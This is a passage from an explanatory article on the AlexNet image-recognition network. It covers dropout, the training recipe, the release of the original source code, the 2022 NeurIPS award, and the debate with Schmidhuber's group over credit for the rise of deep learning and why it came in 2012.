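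For each training image, dropout sets the output of each neuron in the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability 0.5. A neuron then can't rely on particular other neurons to correct its mistakes, so it has to learn something useful by itself. For test images, all the neurons are active, and the program halves their outputs to compensate. If four neurons each output 1, about two are active at a time during training, for an average total of 2. Halving the outputs of all four during testing gives the same total.

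Dropout can also be seen as an ensemble that takes little computation. Each training image passes through a different random selection of neurons, and the full network with halved outputs approximates the average of these selections' predictions. With dropout, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

The AlexNet paper gives no error figure for dropout, but an earlier paper gives one for a similar network. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) reported that dropout cut the top-1 error on the 2010 contest data from 48.6% to 42.4%. That 6.2-point drop overstates the effect of dropout alone because it includes the effect of two large fully connected layers that dropout made usable. The paper's appendix describes the network without dropout as lacking those layers. The CIFAR-10 result, a drop from 16.6% to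 15.6%, has the same problem because the network with dropout had an extra layer. On a speech recognition test, dropout cut the error from 22.7% to 19.7%.

Dropout was important to AlexNet in large part because of its large fully connected layers. The VGG networks kept such layers, but GoogLeNet and ResNet averaged each final feature map and passed the averages straight to the classifier. With AlexNet's 256 final feature maps, that would take 256,000 weights instead of 58.6 million. Ioffe and Szegedy also used less dropout when they introduced batch normalisation, according to Mishkin and colleagues.

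### Why the effects do not add up

The effect of each feature depends on which others are present, so adding up the figures in the table does not show how much each feature contributed to the result.

In a hypothetical example, a network has 25% error with neither of two remedies for overfitting, 20% with either one alone and 18% with both. Together, the remedies reduce error by 7 percentage points. Adding each one separately to the bare network reduces error by 5 points, which would suggest a combined effect of 10. Removing each one separately from the complete network raises error by 2 points, which would suggest a combined effect of 4.

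Mishkin and colleagues saw the first pattern in their own experiments, where the separate gains from a set of later improvements added up to slightly more than the gain from using them all together. Those improvements were therefore mostly independent. There is no such check for AlexNet's features. The AlexNet paper also reports each effect as a single number, without repeated training runs, which makes the 0.3 points for overlapping pooling especially uncertain.

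AlexNet's top-5 error on the 2010 data was 8.7 points lower than the best published Fisher-vector result. The largest top-5 effect in the table is 1.3 points, so no single refinement with a measured top-5 effect comes close to explaining the lead. The lead more plausibly came from the basic design, a large network that learned all its features from a large dataset, together with the methods that made such a network trainable.

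Gradual tuning also helped. The dropout paper of July 2012 reported a top-1 error of 42.4% on the 2010 test images. The abstract by Krizhevsky and colleagues on the conference proceedings website gives 39.7%, with a top-5 error of 18.9%, while the paper itself gives 37.5% and 17.0%. The paper's figures are the ones to use, since the web abstract probably describes an earlier version. It also gives the number of neurons as 500,000 instead of 650,000.

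### The training recipe

The program updated the weights after every batch of 128 images. It used gradient descent with two additions, momentum and weight decay:

v ← 0.9·v − 0.0005·ε·w − ε·g

w ← w + v

Here w is a weight, g is the average gradient of the loss over the batch, ε is the step size and v is the weight's current rate of change. The first term is momentum, which carries over 90% of the previous change. Changes grow to ten times their original size if the gradient keeps pointing the same way, and largely cancel out if it keeps switching direction. The middle term is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. People normally use it to reduce overfitting, but the team found that it also lowered the error on the training images.

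The step size started at 0.01. The team divided it by 10 whenever the validation error stopped improving, which happened three times. This rule was reasonable but probably not the best. In the reduced AlexNet, lowering the step size steadily to zero gave 49.3% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for a few sudden drops.

Training took about 90 passes through the images, or about 900,000 updates at roughly 10,000 batches per pass. It lasted five to six days on the two GTX 580 cards, so the cards processed more than 200 images per second. While they worked on one batch, the main processor loaded images from disk for later batches and did the random cropping and colour changes, so these steps added almost nothing to the training time. The training images took up only 27 GB of disk space, whereas uncompressed Fisher vectors could require terabytes.

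### Who did what, and the original code

Ilya Sutskever proposed using ImageNet, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), an account by a curator at the Computer History Museum in California. Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Alex Krizhevsky, a fellow graduate student, to try it. Krizhevsky had already written cuda-convnet, a program for training CNNs on a GPU, and had used it on CIFAR-10. He extended it to several GPUs and trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, adjusting the settings and retraining for about a year. Geoffrey Hinton, their adviser and the principal investigator, told the museum that Sutskever had thought they should do it and Krizhevsky had made it work.

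The museum released the 2012 source code in March 2025. Hsu had first asked Krizhevsky about it in 2020, but Google owned the code because it had bought the three researchers' company, and the negotiations took five years. Google staff also helped identify the right version among many.

The release matters because much of the code called "AlexNet" online is a reconstruction from the paper. For example, the PyTorch version has 64 filters in its first layer instead of 96 and leaves out response normalisation. It also adds two pixels of padding on each side of a 224-pixel image, which gives 55 filter positions along each side after rounding down. Experiments with that version therefore test a slightly different network from the one that won in 2012. With the original code, researchers can check what Krizhevsky's program did where the paper is unclear or inconsistent, as it is about the input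 size.

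## What did NeurIPS honour in 2022, and did deep learning start in 2012?

NeurIPS gave the AlexNet paper its Test of Time Award for the paper's results and influence, and did not call it the start of deep learning. In November 2022, Agarwal and the three other programme chairs announced that they had looked for a paper from ten years earlier, as was usual, and had chosen this one unanimously. They explained the choice in one sentence, writing that the paper "was presented as the first CNN trained on the ImageNet Challenge", far surpassed the best earlier results, and had since made a huge impact on machine learning.

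Most coverage was similarly restrained. On 28 November, Gormely (2022), in *Vector researchers win top honours at NeurIPS 2022*, called the paper a major breakthrough in image recognition. Gormely wrote for the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre that Hinton advises. In December, Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton’s Forward-Forward Algorithm Charts a New Path for Neural Networks* (2022) described AlexNet as the first CNN to beat the state of the art on ImageNet by a significant margin.

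Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm in which Hinton has invested, made the strongest claim. In its newsletter during the conference week, the firm wrote that the paper had revolutionised AI and called it a "watershed moment" that set off a decade of rapid innovation. This comes close to saying that deep learning began in 2012, although the firm did not use those words.

NeurIPS judged later winners mainly by their influence too. NeurIPS (2024) described the award as recognising ten-year-old papers that have significantly shaped research since. That year it honoured two papers, one on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic data, and one on sequence-to-sequence learning, which Sutskever co-wrote. The organisers noted more than 85,000 citations for the first and 27,000 for the second, and called the second a cornerstone of later work on language models. NeurIPS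 (2025) chose the paper on Faster R-CNN, a system for finding objects in images, and noted its more than 56,700 citations. The organisers also credited it with being the first to replace a hand-designed stage of object detection with a learned one.

The 2022 chairs gave no citation count. Scinapse, an academic search engine, lists about 52,400 citations for the 2012 AlexNet paper, and another index lists 75,678 for its 2017 reprint. Indexes cover different publications and may count the two versions separately, so these figures cannot be used to rank AlexNet against the later winners. They do support the chairs' claim that the paper had a huge impact.

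### Hinton's lecture

In an invited lecture at the conference on 1 December, Hinton proposed an alternative to backpropagation, the method used to train AlexNet. His alternative, the Forward-Forward algorithm, makes two forward passes through the network and sends no error signals back. Each layer adjusts its weights to raise a score called goodness on real data and lower it on artificial "negative" data.

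Hinton (2022) argued in the abstract of *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks* that the cortex could implement this algorithm much more easily than backpropagation. He explained in the interview with Radical Ventures that a brain watching a fast stream of images cannot keep stopping to run its network backwards. Backpropagation also requires an exact model of how every neuron responds, which rules out cheap, low-power analogue hardware.

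The early results for Forward-Forward came from small datasets. Synced reported that the method had a 1.4% error rate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which was about as good as backpropagation, and that its results on CIFAR-10 were competitive. Backpropagation is still the standard way to train large networks.

### Was AlexNet the first CNN on ImageNet?

In the paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they had trained "one of the largest" CNNs to date and achieved by far the best results reported on the contest data. In the official abstract, they claimed only that their error rates were considerably better than earlier ones. These claims are more modest than the chairs' wording, which suggests that the team presented AlexNet as a first.

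The chairs' claim still appears to be right as a statement about contest entries. Eleven teams entered in 2010. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010* (Berg, Li and Deng, 2010) ranked the main learning methods, and none of them was a neural network. A team from the Harbin Institute of Technology did use a neural network, but only to shorten its lists of hand-designed features before passing them to a simpler classifier.

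The closest thing to an earlier CNN was "hminmax", an entry from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a top-5 error of 54.4%. Its name resembles HMAX, a type of model based on the brain's visual system. One team member, Jim Mutch, had built such a model with David Lowe, who designed SIFT. *Object class recognition and localization using sparse features with limited receptive fields* describes their model, which applied edge-detecting Gabor filters at every position and scale, then alternated template matching with max pooling.

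That structure is very similar to a CNN's, but Gabor filters follow a fixed formula, whereas AlexNet learned its filters from labelled photographs. ImageNet's official results describe the MIT entry as concatenated features combined with the output of a linear classifier. The file name refers to colour and "gist", a summary of a scene's layout. The team may have included HMAX features, but nothing in the description suggests that it trained a CNN on the contest images.

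Only four teams entered in 2011, and Russakovsky and colleagues date the arrival of large deep networks in the contest to 2012.

Hinton and colleagues described a CNN trained on the contest data in the dropout paper of July 2012, before the AlexNet paper was published. That network had five convolutional layers. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were co-authors of the dropout paper, so the credit stays with the same group. Another co-author, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, had been on the MIT team in 2010.

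### Were the ideas new?

The claim that deep learning started in 2012 is false if it means that the Toronto team invented it. The table gives earlier dates for AlexNet's main components. Most of these dates come from *2011* (Schmidhuber, 2021). Jürgen Schmidhuber led a rival group at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, and has long argued that North American researchers receive too much of the credit for deep learning.

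| Component | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa, 1970 |
| Convolutional and downsampling layers | Fukushima, 1979 |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | Waibel, 1987 (speech); LeCun and colleagues, 1989 (handwritten postcodes) |
| Max pooling | Yamaguchi and colleagues, 1990 |
| ReLU | Fukushima, 1969 |
| CNNs on graphics cards | Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 |
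| Dropout | Hinton and colleagues, July 2012 |

Schmidhuber complains that the AlexNet paper did not cite Fukushima's work on CNNs or ReLU, and he regards dropout as a variant of a method that Stephen Hanson published in 1990. The 2017 reprint by Krizhevsky and colleagues does cite Fukushima's CNN paper, as well as Linnainmaa's work on backpropagation. But for ReLU it still cites only a 2010 paper by Nair and Hinton, and it does not mention Hanson.

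Hanson's method adds random noise to a network's weights, while dropout acts on whole neurons, so how much credit Hanson deserves for dropout depends on what counts as the same idea. Even if the Toronto group gets full credit, dropout was public months before the AlexNet paper.

The team listed its contributions as the size of the network, the results, a fast GPU program that it released publicly, and several new or unusual features. It did not claim to have invented CNNs.

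### Was it the first success?

Whether AlexNet was deep learning's first major success is a harder question, because deep CNNs had already won several image contests. In February 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group described a fast CNN that ran on graphics cards, which Schmidhuber calls DanNet. According to Schmidhuber, it won four contests in a row before AlexNet's victory:

- recognising handwritten Chinese characters (May 2011)
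- recognising traffic signs (August 2011)
- image segmentation, which means dividing an image into regions (spring 2012)
- finding dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue (September 2012)

In the traffic-sign contest, DanNet had an error rate of 0.56%, compared with 1.16% for people and 1.69% for the next-best program, which came from Yann LeCun's team. Both programs were CNNs, and the contest took place a year before AlexNet.

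Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in this history, but other sources support the main facts. On 28 November 2012, before the AlexNet paper appeared at the conference, an interviewer quoted in KDnuggets' *How Deep Learning Keeps Winning Competitions* (2012) mentioned a New York Times report that a program from Schmidhuber's team had beaten rival software and a human expert the year before. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, also puts Cireşan and colleagues before AlexNet. In *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, Raschka traces the training of convolutional networks on GPUs back to 2006 but notes that the earlier programs were less flexible.

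Krizhevsky and his colleagues in Toronto also cited two papers by the Swiss group and described their own two-GPU design as somewhat similar to one of the group's networks.

Neural networks had won other kinds of contest even earlier. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* has sections on winners from 1994 and 2003. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), Schmidhuber counts eight wins by his group between 2009 and 2012, some with recurrent networks, which process sequences such as handwriting.

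The main reply to Schmidhuber is that these image contests were smaller and narrower than ImageNet. Traffic signs follow standard designs, and a program for finding dividing cells has to recognise only one kind of object. ImageNet's photographs show 1,000 kinds of object in ordinary settings. Krizhevsky and colleagues write in their paper that tens of thousands of images are enough for simple recognition tasks, but that objects in realistic settings vary too much for a set that small.

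This reply is persuasive about ImageNet, but the earlier wins still count. They covered four quite different tasks, so one easy dataset does not explain them. Schmidhuber's group did not enter ImageNet between 2010 and 2012, so there is no direct comparison between DanNet and AlexNet on the same photographs. It is fair to credit Cireşan and colleagues as the first to win image contests with deep CNNs, and the Toronto team as the first to do so on a large and varied collection of photographs.

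Deep learning was also working in speech recognition before the 2012 ImageNet result, so a history that begins with ImageNet is incomplete. In July 2012 Hinton and colleagues could already cite several studies in which deep networks beat the older Gaussian mixture models, both on a standard test and on more realistic tasks with large vocabularies. The networks replaced only the part of each speech recogniser that matches short stretches of sound to units of speech. They also used pre-training, which the basic version of AlexNet did not.

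### When did computer vision change its methods?

There is a much stronger case that computer vision adopted deep learning in 2012 than that deep learning started then. All five of SuperVision's rivals that year used Fisher vectors. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the vast majority of entries used CNNs in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. They call 2012 a turning point, but one of them is Fei-Fei Li, whose group built ImageNet, so this is partly Li's own judgement of the contest.

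Participation also jumped to 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and rose to 36 in 2014. Of the 18 teams that entered classification in 2013 using only the supplied training data, nine beat SuperVision's 2012 score of 16.4%.

Some of the teams that lost in 2012 switched to neural networks. The University of Amsterdam team cut its classification error from 29.6% in 2012 to 14.3% in 2013. It also won that year's new object detection task with a system that used a CNN to rescore its results. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2% over the same period, and then to 7.3% in 2014 with the VGG networks. These teams had built some of the best Fisher-vector systems, so their switch is better evidence of AlexNet's influence than praise from people who already believed in neural networks.

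LeCun's group at New York University, which had worked on CNNs for decades, entered in 2013 and won the localisation task.

Older methods remained in use for some time. Amsterdam's detection system still relied mainly on hand-designed colour features, and Russakovsky and colleagues write that methods based on Fisher vectors continued to perform strongly through 2014. The contest entries are also an imperfect sample of computer vision, since a team that wanted to win in 2013 had good reason to copy the previous winner. But Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in their epilogue that the wider field switched to deep networks within a year or two, and that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu came to use them widely.

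This evidence also bears on Schmidhuber's claim that DanNet "triggers" the CNN revolution in 2011, because the sudden change in what vision researchers did came after AlexNet. More than a year passed between the traffic-sign win and the ImageNet deadline of September 2012, yet none of the five rival teams had switched to CNNs, whereas most entrants had done so a year after AlexNet. In Schmidhuber's favour, his group's paper reached the leading computer vision conference only in July 2012, which left other teams little time to react. DanNet may also have influenced the field indirectly, through the Toronto team that cited it.

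### Why did it happen in 2012?

In the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues give much of the credit to the people who developed CNNs over many years, but call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Schmidhuber argues that the only really important task at the time was speeding up known training methods with graphics cards, and that winning vision contests required neither ReLU nor dropout.

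Data cannot be the whole explanation, because the contest's 1.2 million training images had been available since 2010 and two contests passed without a CNN. Cireşan and colleagues also won their contests without ImageNet. But overfitting was a problem for AlexNet even with that many images, so the network could hardly have worked on the much smaller collections used before.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a version of their network on a larger part of ImageNet, with 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories, and it again beat the older methods. Its top-5 error was 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best published result. The gap in percentage points was more than twice as large as on the 2010 contest data, but the proportional reduction in error was about a third in both cases.

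Hardware was just as necessary. Schmidhuber reports that the Swiss group's program made deep CNNs run 60 times faster on graphics cards. If the same speed-up applied to AlexNet, its training run of five to six days would have taken 300 to 360 days without the cards, and Krizhevsky could not have spent a year adjusting the network and retraining it. This estimate is rough because the speed-up depends on the network and the machines. The hardware does not explain the exact date either, because researchers had been running CNNs on graphics cards since 2006.

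The results on the 2010 contest data show how much the method mattered once the data and hardware were in place:

| System | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Toronto CNN without dropout, July 2012 | 48.6% |
| Contest winner, 2010 | 47.2% |
| Best published Fisher-vector result | 45.7% |
| Toronto CNN with dropout, July 2012 | 42.4% |
| AlexNet, as published | 37.5% |

The first CNN in the table used the images and the graphics cards but still did slightly worse than the older methods. Adding dropout, which allowed larger layers, put the team 3.3 points ahead. Further changes, including a larger network spread over two cards, widened the lead to 8.2 points.

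This counts against Schmidhuber's view that speed was all that mattered, at least for ImageNet. Dropout may have been unnecessary for recognising traffic signs, but the Toronto group's first CNN would not have beaten Fisher vectors without dropout or some other improvement. ReLU probably mattered too, given how poorly the reduced AlexNet did with tanh.

No one can divide the credit exactly, because each factor depended on the others. Dropout was useful because the network was large enough to overfit, and the team could train such a large network only because it had graphics cards. By 2011 the images and fast GPU programs for CNNs both existed, so another group might well have achieved a similar result within a few years. The Toronto team succeeded in 2012 because it chose ImageNet when other neural-network groups had not, found a way to control overfitting, and kept improving the network.
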